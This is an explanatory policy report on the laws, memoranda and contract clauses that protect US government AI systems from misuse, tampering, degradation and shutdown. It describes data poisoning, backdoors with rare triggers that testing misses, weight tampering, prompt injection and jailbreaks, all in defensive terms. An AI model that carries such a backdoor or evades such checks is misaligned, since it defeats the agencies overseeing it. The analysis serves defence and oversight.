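# Protecting the training data, algorithms and models of government AI systems from misuse, alteration and degradation

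## The parts of a government AI system and the ways they can be harmed

A government AI system is software that a public body builds, buys or rents, and whose behaviour comes at least partly from patterns in data rather than from rules programmers wrote. Agencies use them to sort claims and job applications, predict when equipment will fail, search records and draft text. Criminals, hostile states, careless staff and accidents can harm these systems, like any other government computer system. But an AI system has more parts that determine what it does, and several of them are hard to inspect.

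The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists four harms that federal contracts for AI should address: misuse, unauthorised alteration, degradation, and rendering inoperable. The Act covers stand-alone AI and AI that is part of another system or business process, but not common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors or map navigation systems. It does not define the four harms, so their meaning has to come from ordinary usage and older security law.

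American official vocabulary has lately shifted. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security standards, accordingly renamed its project on safeguards for AI *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Legal definitions stay as they were for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

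### The components

In this hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a week. A model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles past fraud. Claims that score above 0.8 go to an investigator, and the agency pays the rest automatically. The investigator uses an AI assistant, built on a large language model (a system that generates text), to summarise the claimant's file and look up the relevant rule in the agency's policy manuals.

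A component is any part that can alter the system's behaviour if it is changed. NIST gives training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples. NIST (2026) adds machine learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and computing environments in a draft outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores or classifies.

Training data are the examples from which a model learns, including data used later to adapt it. Here they are several years of old claims, each of which an investigator has marked fraudulent or honest. If someone marks the frauds that passed through one bank as honest, the model will learn to treat use of that bank as a sign of honesty. In *AI Data Security* (2025), three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts warn that anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's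 logic. They want new data and user feedback to get the same protection as the original training set. For the benefits agency, that includes every investigator's verdict it uses to retrain the model. Tampering with the test data, which the agency holds back to measure accuracy, can hide a fault in the model but does not cause one.

Training code and algorithms turn each claim into numbers and adjust the model until its scores match the investigators' verdicts. Much of this code comes from outside libraries. A single line that discards incomplete records might remove most claims from people without a fixed address, leaving the model almost no data about them. *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, in Communications of the ACM, warns about such small, unnoticed changes in the steps that extract and convert data.

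A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In the simplest scoring model, the program multiplies each fact about a claim by a weight and adds up the results. If someone sets the weight on "changed bank account last month" to zero, that fact no longer affects the score. A large language model has billions of weights in many layers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, which changes some or all of its weights.

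Instructions and settings affect how a finished model behaves. Examples are the 0.8 cut-off and the standing instruction that the assistant cite a rule for every statement. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lets more fraud through without changing any of the model's weights. NIST cautions that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Connected document stores also affect the assistant's behaviour, so anyone who edits the policy manual can change the assistant's answers without retraining the model.

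The system also includes the hardware on which the agency trains and runs the models. This is its most ordinary component, so NIST's list of candidate safeguards for predictive AI includes automatic voltage controls and environmental alarms.

### Four harms, with and without an attacker

An outsider or someone with legitimate access can cause each harm, or it can happen without any particular person causing it. The cases below all concern the hypothetical fraud-screening model.

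| Harm | Outsider | Insider or supplier | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraud ring files hundreds of small claims to learn which details keep a score under 0.8 | A caseworker runs a former partner's details through the model | Another office applies the model to pension claims, which its training data did not cover |
| Unauthorised alteration | An intruder swaps the weights file for one that scores any claim naming a certain employer as safe | The supplier of a software library changes how it rounds incomes and tells nobody | A script meant for a test machine overwrites the live cut-off |
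| Degradation | Fraudsters flood the claims form with junk, and the next retraining makes the model worse for everyone | A contractor skips the retraining it owes, and accuracy slips | Rents rise sharply, and honest claims start to look like the frauds of three years ago |
| Rendering inoperable | Attackers overload the scoring service with requests | A departing administrator deletes the weights and the backups | Automatic retraining runs out of control and takes all the computing capacity |

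Misuse is the least precise of the four words. In the 2022 Act's passage on pilot projects, Congress listed using data that "substantially differ from the training data" as an example of manipulation or misuse. On that reading, the pensions office has misused the model, even though everyone there meant well.

Whether a change to the system, such as a new rounding rule, is routine maintenance or an unauthorised alteration depends on whether the agency approved it. An agency that has never written down who may change the cut-off will struggle to say whether a given change was unauthorised.

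The case of the rising rents is an example of drift, which is degradation that occurs because the world no longer matches the data the model learned from. NSA, CISA and FBI call drift natural and expected, and say that operators need to update models regularly. Their guidance lists several causes. An upstream system may start sending kilometres instead of miles. Something entirely new may appear, such as a type of malware that was not in an anti-virus model's training data. The relation between inputs and outputs may also change, as when a merger gives staff new patterns of access that a security model mistakes for an attack. Small losses in performance can become large and increasingly difficult to correct if operators don't address them.

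The runaway retraining in the bottom row comes from NIST's draft outline, where one aim of monitoring is to prevent a "self-inflicted" denial of service from uncontrolled model updates.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms with an older scheme, which federal law also uses. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, information security means protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction to provide three properties. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see it, and availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

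Unauthorised alteration is an integrity failure, and making a system inoperable is an availability failure. Degradation can be either. In GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, Elham Tabassi of NIST makes this distinction for data poisoning, which means inserting or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Poisoning violates availability if it worsens the model on all inputs, and integrity if it targets a small set of cases, which is harder to detect.

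Drift fits the scheme less well than either. When rents rise, the model's scores can get worse even though nobody has modified anything and the model still returns a score within a second. Access to bad scores is arguably not "reliable" access to information, but the statutory wording suits files and networks better than predictions. An agency that protected only the three classic properties, read narrowly, could leave drift to whoever runs the model and believe its security work was done.

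Misuse does not fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability, although the U.S. Code lists unauthorised use among the dangers to information security. A caseworker who looks up a former partner with a valid password leaves the model intact and running, and at most breaches confidentiality. A fraud ring does not even need a password, because anyone may file a claim. The Code's definition of an "incident" is more useful here because it includes violating an acceptable use policy, so misuse by staff counts as a security incident once the agency has a policy that forbids it.

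NIST's researchers had the same difficulty when classifying attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks partly by the property that the attacker wants to break. Misuse needed a separate class, which NIST lists for generative AI but not for predictive AI. The fraud-screening model is predictive, so the 2022 Act covers misuse of it but NIST's classification has no class for that harm. Integrity also has a wider meaning in this literature than in the Act. Vassilev's slides on the subject describe an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output. A fraudster who words a claim so that it scores below 0.8 violates integrity in this sense without modifying anything the agency holds.

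The four harms don't include theft, because copying a weights file doesn't alter the system or stop it from working. But NIST warns that stolen information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks. With a copy of the weights, the fraud ring could test its claims privately instead of submitting hundreds of them through the public form.

### Why a changed model is hard to notice

When someone tampers with ordinary software, a programmer can compare the new code with the old, find the altered lines and work out what they do. Comparing two versions of a large model's weights file shows which numbers changed but not what the change does, because no single weight stands for a rule such as "trust this employer" and the model's behaviour comes from very many weights acting together. An analyst can read the weights of a small scoring model one by one if there are only thirty, but few models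 of current interest are that small.

Legitimate updates make tampering with a model's weights harder to detect. Retraining can change every weight at once, so comparing the new file with the old one does not show whether the new one is sound. If someone tampered with the training data, there is no clean file to compare against, because the weights were already wrong when training produced them.

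The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour, which works well for broad damage and poorly for narrow damage. Suppose the intruder's version of the fraud model contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the trigger is an employer's name that occurs in one claim in 100,000. A test on 5,000 randomly chosen claims has about a 5% chance of including at least one such claim (1 − 0.99999^5,000 ≈ 0.049). If the test includes one, it adds a single wrong score to the many that any fraud model produces. An intruder can reduce the chance of including such a claim to zero by inventing a name that no real employer has.

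NSA, CISA and FBI advise operators that slow and gradual change probably means drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means an attack. This is only a reasonable first guess. A switch from miles to kilometres, which the agencies list among the innocent causes of change, would take effect overnight. A backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, and an attacker can poison data a little at a time.

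### Which components the agency holds

How much of this an agency can check depends on how it got the system. It may build a model in-house or adapt one from open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. It may rent a model, sending inputs to the supplier's computers and getting outputs back. Or the AI may come as part of another product, such as case-management software with a fraud-flagging module. The usual division is as follows, though contracts vary.

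| Component | Built in-house | Adapted from open weights | Rented through an interface | Embedded in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All | Fine-tuning data only | None, or fine-tuning data only | Usually none |
| Training code | All, apart from outside libraries | Fine-tuning code only | None | None |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No, or a sealed copy |
| Instructions and settings | All | All | The agency's own, but not the supplier's | Whatever the product exposes |
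| Connected documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, though copies may sit with the supplier | Sometimes |
| Hardware | Yes, or leased | Yes, or leased | No | Depends on where the product runs |

An agency that uses an open-weight model has its own copy of the file, which nobody can change remotely, but it lacks the model's history. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the developer of such a base model should certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, and they urge caution where no such assurance exists. Communications of the ACM points out that an attacker can also fine-tune an open model to produce harmful output and redistribute it under the original's name.

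An agency that rents a model can observe only the model's behaviour. The supplier can replace the weights between requests, and unless the contract requires notice, the agency may learn of the change from its own error rates. AI embedded in other software can be even harder to monitor, because the agency may not know it is there. The 2022 Act would cover the fraud-flagging module as AI integrated into another system, but probably not a writing aid in the caseworkers' word processor.

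### What security law already requires of any federal system

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) applies to agency systems whether or not they contain AI. The U.S. Code's *§ 3554. Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to provide protection in proportion to the risk and size of the possible harm. This duty extends to systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so the agency keeps it when it rents a model from a supplier.

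The agency must assess its risks periodically and have policies that reduce them to an acceptable level at reasonable cost, over the whole life of each system. It must train its staff and contractors, fix the deficiencies it finds, and have plans for keeping systems running. It also needs procedures for detecting and reporting incidents. If an incident is major, the agency must notify committees of Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it happened. The agency must also test its controls, which are the specific safeguards that a security standard names and an assessor can check. How often it tests them depends on risk, but it must do so at least once a year. If the benefits agency retrains its fraud model every week, a yearly test covers one version in 52.

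Federal software teams spend much of their time on the authorisation to operate, which *Authorization to Operate Field Guide*, by Butler and Douglas, describes as the formal decision by which a senior official allows a system to run and explicitly accepts the risk. This step comes from executive policy, in *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. FISMA's section on agency duties does not mention it. For cloud services, which include most rented models, agencies can use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). According to OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), FedRAMP provides a standard, reusable approach to security assessments and authorisations.

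NIST proposes to adapt the existing federal catalogue of controls for AI rather than replace it. Its August 2025 concept paper, as Waters (2025) reports in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, singled out "model integrity, training data security, and potential misuse" as risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Frequent retraining complicates authorisation. An official who authorises the fraud-screening model in January accepts the risk of the weights in use that month, but the agency may have replaced them eight times by March. NIST's draft would have agencies scan for vulnerabilities again after significant changes to a model or its pipeline, but it leaves each agency to decide when a retrained model has changed enough to count.

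## What US statutes require

FISMA protects AI systems because they are computer systems. Since 2022 Congress has also passed provisions specific to AI, first for federal purchasing generally and then for the armed forces. The 2022 law requires almost no one to secure AI systems. A 2025 law will require defence contractors to do so once the Department of Defense has written the rules.

### The 2022 Act: contracts that "include considerations"

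Section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, gave the Director of OMB one year to develop a means of ensuring that federal contracts for AI systems and services met four requirements. The contracts had to align with federal guidance on AI, address privacy and civil rights, and address the ownership and security of data that a contractor handles for the government. They also had to "include considerations for securing the training data, algorithms, and other components" of AI systems against misuse, unauthorized alteration, degradation and being rendered inoperable.

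Section 7224(d) requires the Director to develop a means of ensuring that contracts include considerations for securing the components of AI systems, but it does not require anyone to secure them. Suppose the benefits agency buys its fraud-screening model from a supplier. A clause requiring the supplier to report any change to the weights within a day would satisfy the text. On a literal reading, so would a clause in which the supplier states that it has considered the risk of tampering and thinks it low. An agency's lawyers might well insist on more, but the section gives them little basis for doing so.

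There was a case for soft wording in 2022, because NIST's concept paper on AI controls was still more than two and a half years away and a safeguard that suits a small scoring model may make no sense for a large language model. Congress left the substance to people with more expertise. In developing the security considerations, the Director must consult the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of NIST and the Director of National Intelligence. This requirement applies only to the security considerations, while a working group drawn from interagency councils advises on the whole package. The list of those the Director must consult does not include the Secretary of Defense or suppliers.

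The Director "should" update the means continuously and "shall" update it within two years of enactment and at least every two years after that. On the slowest timetable the law allows, the updates fall in December 2024 and December 2026. The subsection expires on 23 December 2027, before a third update would be due. Expiry ends the Director's statutory duty but does not cancel clauses in contracts that agencies have already signed. Until the subsection expires, the Director must brief three congressional committees every quarter until the means is in use and every year after that. Those briefings are the only enforcement in the subsection. OMB has carried out the duty through purchasing memoranda, which are much more specific than the statute.

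The Act does not apply to any element of the intelligence community, so intelligence agencies need not follow the considerations on which the Director of National Intelligence advises. Several of those agencies, including the NSA, are part of the Department of Defense. The rest of that department is exempt from the Act's requirement to keep an inventory of AI uses, but section 7224 contains no such exemption.

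The exclusion of common commercial products has probably become more important since 2022, when the AI in word processors mostly corrected spelling. Suppliers have since added large language models to word processors, and the exclusion, read literally, still covers them. A chatbot that an agency buys as a standalone product is harder to exclude, because its AI is not embedded in another product.

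### Homeland Security's shorter list

Section 7224(b) similarly required the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue policies and procedures on acquiring and using AI within 180 days of enactment. These had to ensure "full consideration" of privacy and civil rights, and of security against misuse, degradation and "rending [sic] inoperable".

This list omits unauthorised alteration. Congress gave no reason in the text, and the omission may be accidental. Read strictly, the list does not cover the tampering that is hardest to notice. An intruder who replaces a weights file with a less accurate one has degraded the system, so the department's policies must consider that case. If the new file contains a backdoor but is otherwise just as accurate, the system still runs and has not degraded. The intruder's later use of the backdoor would count as misuse, but by then the department may have been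 running the altered model for some time.

The difference probably has little practical effect, because FISMA already requires the department to protect its systems against unauthorised modification, and section 7224(d) covers its AI contracts as it does other agencies'. It matters mainly for the department's policies on AI that it builds itself. Those policies also have no expiry date, since the 2027 sunset applies only to subsection (d).

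Congress included one oversight provision, which gave the department's Inspector General 180 days to identify the training and investment the office's staff needed to understand AI systems and the best practices for auditing them. The provision did not require the Inspector General to audit any AI system.

### Section 1512: a policy for the Department of Defense

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act refers to the Department of Defense, which now also uses "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order of September 2025.

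*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to "develop and implement" a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days. This wording is much stronger than "include considerations", but it binds the department and not its suppliers. The policy must cover the whole life cycle of each system, adopt industry-recognised frameworks, and train staff to spot weaknesses specific to AI. It must also address seven threats that the section names but does not define, so the meanings below are the usual ones.

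| Threat named in section 1512 | Usual meaning | Nearest of the four harms |
|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Someone hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when the file is opened | Any of them, depending on the code |
| Model tampering | Someone changes a model without permission | Unauthorised alteration |
| Data leakage | The system reveals data from its training or from connected files | None |
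| Adversarial prompt injection | Someone plants text in a document, and the model treats it as an instruction | Misuse |
| Model extraction | Someone copies a model, for example by training another on its answers | None |
| Model jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions | Misuse |
| Supply chain attack | Someone compromises a component before it reaches the department | Unauthorised alteration |

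The list covers theft and leakage, which are not among the 2022 Act's four harms. It covers degradation and shutdown less fully. The nearest provision requires testing, auditing and monitoring standards that protect "integrity and resilience" against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. Drift involves neither corruption nor manipulation, so a policy could satisfy section 1512 without addressing a model that had gone out of date.

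The Secretary must also review how well the department's AI security practices work and report the findings to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It must identify gaps in existing measures and any further powers or money the department needs.

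Section 1532 of the act, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the Secretary grants a waiver for a particular case. Compliance with a ban based on country of origin is far easier to check than compliance with a duty to prevent tampering. But such a ban does not address the risk that someone alters an approved supplier's model before it is delivered.

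### Section 1513: a framework that is to bind contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closest in US statute to placing a direct duty on AI suppliers. The Secretary of Defense first develops a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices. The Secretary then amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action", to require contractors to implement those practices. The duty applies to any entity whose contract or other agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting covered AI.

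Covered technology means an AI system that the department acquires, together with "all associated components" in its development and deployment. The U.S. Congress named five kinds:

- source code
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- data used in its development
- software used to evaluate its trustworthiness.

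This list is better than the 2022 Act's "training data, algorithms, and other components". It names weights, which the Act leaves to "other components". "Data used in the development" is broad enough to include test data, and the last item covers the software that runs the tests. The definition does not mention standing instructions, settings or connected documents, though "all associated components" may cover them. It also does not clearly cover models that the department builds for itself rather than acquires, which would come under the section 1512 policy. It seems to cover rented models, since the provision names hosting companies.

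The framework must cover insider threats, supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning, adversarial tampering, and the exposure or theft of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring, and incident reporting. The Congressional Research Service lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but the enacted text has them in section 1513.

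Security under the framework has to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". Suppose a contractor supplies a model that predicts when helicopter gearboxes will fail. If an enemy altered it to miss failures, helicopters could crash, so the framework should require a matching level of protection. Helicopters could also crash if the model became less accurate because the fleet had moved to a desert base, but the proportionality rule doesn't cover that risk because it involves no theft or tampering. The rule also doesn't cover the risk of a supplier switching its model off, which the White House has addressed separately in a memorandum, NSPM-11. ML Strategies, a consultancy, describes the memorandum as barring companies from being able to disable or degrade military AI without government approval.

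The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. These requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. The section does not define "highly capable". It also does not describe what each tier must withstand, whereas the security levels that the research organisation RAND has proposed for model weights do. Congress also wanted any extra requirements at this level to be designed, where feasible, for all of the department's software, with AI-specific parts where necessary. Suppliers would then not have to follow a separate set of rules for AI, but the AI-specific parts might get less attention.

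The Secretary must then weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits of the requirements. Congress did not indicate which should take priority. The instruction makes sense because a rule that drives good suppliers away can leave the department with worse systems. But delays are easier to see than security benefits, because a late delivery shows up in the schedule at once. A backdoor does no harm until someone uses it, and the department may never learn how many the requirements prevented. Officials who want lighter requirements will probably find it easier to produce supporting numbers than those who want stricter ones.

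### Deadlines without publication

The section 1512 policy and an update to Congress on the department's progress on section 1513 were due on 16 June 2026. The section 1512 report was due on 31 August. Neither section requires the department to publish these documents, and the deadlines alone do not establish that they exist. It remains unclear whether the department met the deadlines.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that neither the framework itself nor the contractor requirements had a deadline. The framework must contain a plan with timelines and milestones, but the Secretary chooses them. The firm compares this with the department's existing certification scheme for contractors, which began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect.

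### The certification scheme and its suspension

That scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Section 1513 requires the Secretary to make the AI framework, to the maximum extent feasible, "an extension or augmentation" of the department's existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC.

The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect the government information on their own computers. It has three levels, based on how sensitive that information is. Much of it is controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify, such as technical drawings. The security requirements for such material come from NIST's Special Publication 800-171. A contractor at Level 2 either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor, and the department's own assessors handle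 Level 3.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CMMC Phase 2 a pause not a pass* (2026) warns that the levels are easy to confuse with the phases, which are steps in the rollout. According to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), four phases were planned, and the first began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that Phase II, due a year later, would have required companies handling controlled unclassified information to have an outside assessment in order to win a contract.

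On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and cited reports, some from the Small Business Administration, that the scheme was pushing innovative companies out of defence work. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memorandum directed contracting officers to remove outside assessments at Level 2, and all Level 3 requirements, from solicitations and existing contracts.

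Contractors must still follow the NIST standard and the DFARS clause that requires them to safeguard defence information. They must still assess themselves, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year, and the department will carry out some assessments of its own. A company that knowingly affirms something false risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

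The suspension removes an outside check on AI requirements that have not yet been written. Section 1513 does not depend on Phase II, and the Secretary could still add AI requirements to DFARS now. But if those requirements extend CMMC in its present form, the company that trained a model will usually judge for itself whether it protected the training data. This matters more for some safeguards than for others. An outside assessor can easily establish who has access to a weights file and whether the contractor logs changes to it, while a contractor assessing itself may be too lenient on both. Even under Phase II, assessors would have had much more trouble finding a backdoor in the weights.

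CMMC exists to keep information from leaking, while much of the AI framework in section 1513 concerns tampering. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, as saying that CMMC never mentioned the resilience of a manufacturing line because "It's all about … data". Similarly, keeping a model's files confidential does not keep the model working correctly. Contractors have also complained that the department marks controlled information inconsistently. The holder of an unmarked training dataset may not know that the rules apply to it.

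Davies wants to move away from "point-in-time assessments" altogether because a company can pass one and still be insecure. The argument is stronger for AI than for most software, because frequent retraining makes a certificate out of date as quickly as an authorisation to operate. In response, outside assessors have asked how anyone will prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies conceded that the department still has to resolve this.

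A task force had 60 days to recommend changes. Harper reports that it received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that staff were still reading them on 9 September. More than half of the respondents favoured the pause. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

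### Bills before Congress

The defence act for fiscal 2027 is close to completion but not yet law. The Senate's committee reported its version on 16 June 2026, the House passed its own on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. Products of this kind generally search an organisation's systems for sensitive data and flag where it is exposed.

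The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, went further by including a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. This was an early draft, and its wording may differ from that of the December bill.

The draft defines reportable incidents and vulnerabilities unusually broadly. Incidents include any event in which an AI system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability" in real or realistic conditions. An incident doesn't require an attacker, so the gearbox model that lost accuracy in the desert would count. Near misses also count if they could foreseeably have led to significant harm. An untriggered backdoor would be a reportable vulnerability because it is an exploitable weakness that could compromise the system's integrity. Together, the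 two definitions cover all four harms better than any enacted provision does.

An official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. Department-wide cases would require a written correction plan and confirmation that any fixes were in place "before continued operational use". The draft protects people who report in good faith, including subcontractors, from retaliation. This matters because the engineer who notices a strange change in a model often works for the company with the most to lose from reporting it. The subcommittee text also includes a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, so its drafters evidently did not see reporting as a reason to slow deployment.

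In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed separate rules for the largest suppliers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department of Defense, subject to further conditions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights and training. They would also have to disclose suspected incidents affecting security, integrity or availability, and any sabotage of data or models. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of learning that the problem was material.

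The companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This schedule suits technology that changes every few weeks better than a yearly affirmation does. The $100 million threshold is more debatable. The department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies in 2025, so the bill targets firms of that size. A small company that fine-tunes a model for a weapons programme for $5 million would have no obligations under the bill, even if tampering with that model would do more direct damage.

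Two bills from July 2026 would apply beyond defence. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) counts unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration (copying data out of a system) among its "critical safety incidents". A Senate bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines an AI safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment. Under that definition, an alteration could count as an incident before it harmed anyone, but someone would first have to judge whether it had increased the risk enough.

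### The provisions side by side

None of the enacted provisions names a penalty for failing to protect an AI system. Any sanction on a supplier has to come from its contract, which the government can enforce by withholding payment or terminating it. The statutes establish who has a duty and how strictly it is worded, but purchasing documents and audits are better evidence of whether a particular contract contains a usable clause and whether the supplier obeys it. The table compares the enacted provisions with the House subcommittee's draft on incident reporting.

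| Provision | Who is bound | Components named | Harms named | Main verb | Sanction in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7224(d), 2022 | Director of OMB | Training data, algorithms, other components | All four | Ensure that contracts "include considerations" | None; briefings to Congress |
| Section 7224(b), 2022 | Secretary of Homeland Security | AI-enabled systems and associated data | Misuse, degradation, rendering inoperable | Issue policies that ensure "full consideration" | None |
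| Section 1512, 2025 | Secretary of Defense | AI systems, applications and models | Seven threats, including tampering, extraction and jailbreaks | "Develop and implement" a policy | None; report to Congress |
| Section 1513, 2025 | Secretary of Defense, then contractors through DFARS or similar | Code, weights, methods, development data, evaluation software | Mainly tampering, poisoning, exposure and theft | "Require" contractors "to implement" practices | None; contract remedies once a clause exists |
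| House draft on incident reporting, May 2026 (not law) | Secretary of Defense | AI systems and related components | Degradation, unintended harm, breach of guardrails, exploitable weaknesses | "Require prompt reporting" | In department-wide cases, confirmed fixes before continued use |

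## What purchasing memoranda and contract clauses require

The 2022 Act directs OMB to ensure that contracts address security, but a supplier must do only what its contract requires. OMB advises agencies on contract terms through memoranda, and agencies write clauses based on that advice. The government-wide clause that took effect in October 2026 protects the government's data much better than it protects the models that process the data.

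### OMB's two memoranda

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, was the "initial means" that section 7224(d) called for. OMB issued it on 24 September 2024, nine months after the statutory deadline.

M-24-18 narrowed the Act's exclusion for common commercial products. Agencies had to ask whether a product was widely available to the public and whether it had substantial uses apart from AI. The memorandum would probably not cover an ordinary word processor that corrects spelling or suggests text, but it would probably cover a version customised for the agency or one that staff use mainly for its AI.

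On security, OMB concentrated on evidence of how the supplier made the model. Agencies "may consider requesting" training logs that record the data sources, data cleaning and settings in enough detail to reproduce or verify the training. Where practicable, suppliers should document the training procedure to show the model's authenticity, provenance and security. Agencies should also be able to examine the model's artifacts, meaning the files that training produces, such as the weights.

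Training logs are more useful for small models than for large ones. The benefits agency could retrain a thirty-weight fraud model in minutes and compare the result with the file it had received. A mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the file after training. Retraining a large language model would cost roughly as much as training it the first time, so few agencies would try. Even a perfect match would not rule out data poisoning, because retraining on the same poisoned examples would produce the same backdoor.

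OMB's language on degradation was firmer, but only for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The fraud model would almost certainly qualify, since it influences who gets paid. Contracts for such systems had to let the agency monitor performance regularly and give it enough access and time to test the system in real conditions. The agency had to use its own test data and, as far as practicable, withhold that data from the supplier. If it could not apply the required safeguards, it had to stop using the system.

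OMB also suggested a term requiring suppliers to roll back to the previous version if a new one fell short of agreed standards. Rolling back works well against a bad update if the supplier has kept the old weights, but it doesn't address drift, because the previous version was trained on even older data.

M-24-18 used "must" for the harm that is easiest to measure, since any agency can count a model's errors. It used "may consider" for training records, which are some of the best evidence of unauthorised alteration, because many suppliers treated them as trade secrets in 2024 and a strict demand for them might have left agencies with few bidders.

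The memorandum also called for two contract terms that affect security indirectly. One permanently prohibits suppliers from using an agency's inputs and outputs to train commercial models. The other keeps the system's components and underlying code available for as long as the agency needs them, for example to retrain the model. OMB presented the second as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier, but it also protects availability.

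In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The new memorandum kept the restriction on training models with government data, and Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links a later contract ban on such training to it. M-25-22 also kept the aim of avoiding dependence on one supplier and added a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States. Agencies can still ask for training logs, but M-24-18, which prompted them to, no longer applies.

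### One clause, three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government use. In 2026 it wrote a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, for these contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. GSA published a heavily revised draft for comment on 17 June and, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, announced the final version on 28 September.

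The final version is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts without first completing formal rulemaking. It works as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones.

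PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) and Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) describe the June terms. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, covers many of the terms now in force.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
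|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the title | AI systems | Data within large language models | Data within large language models |
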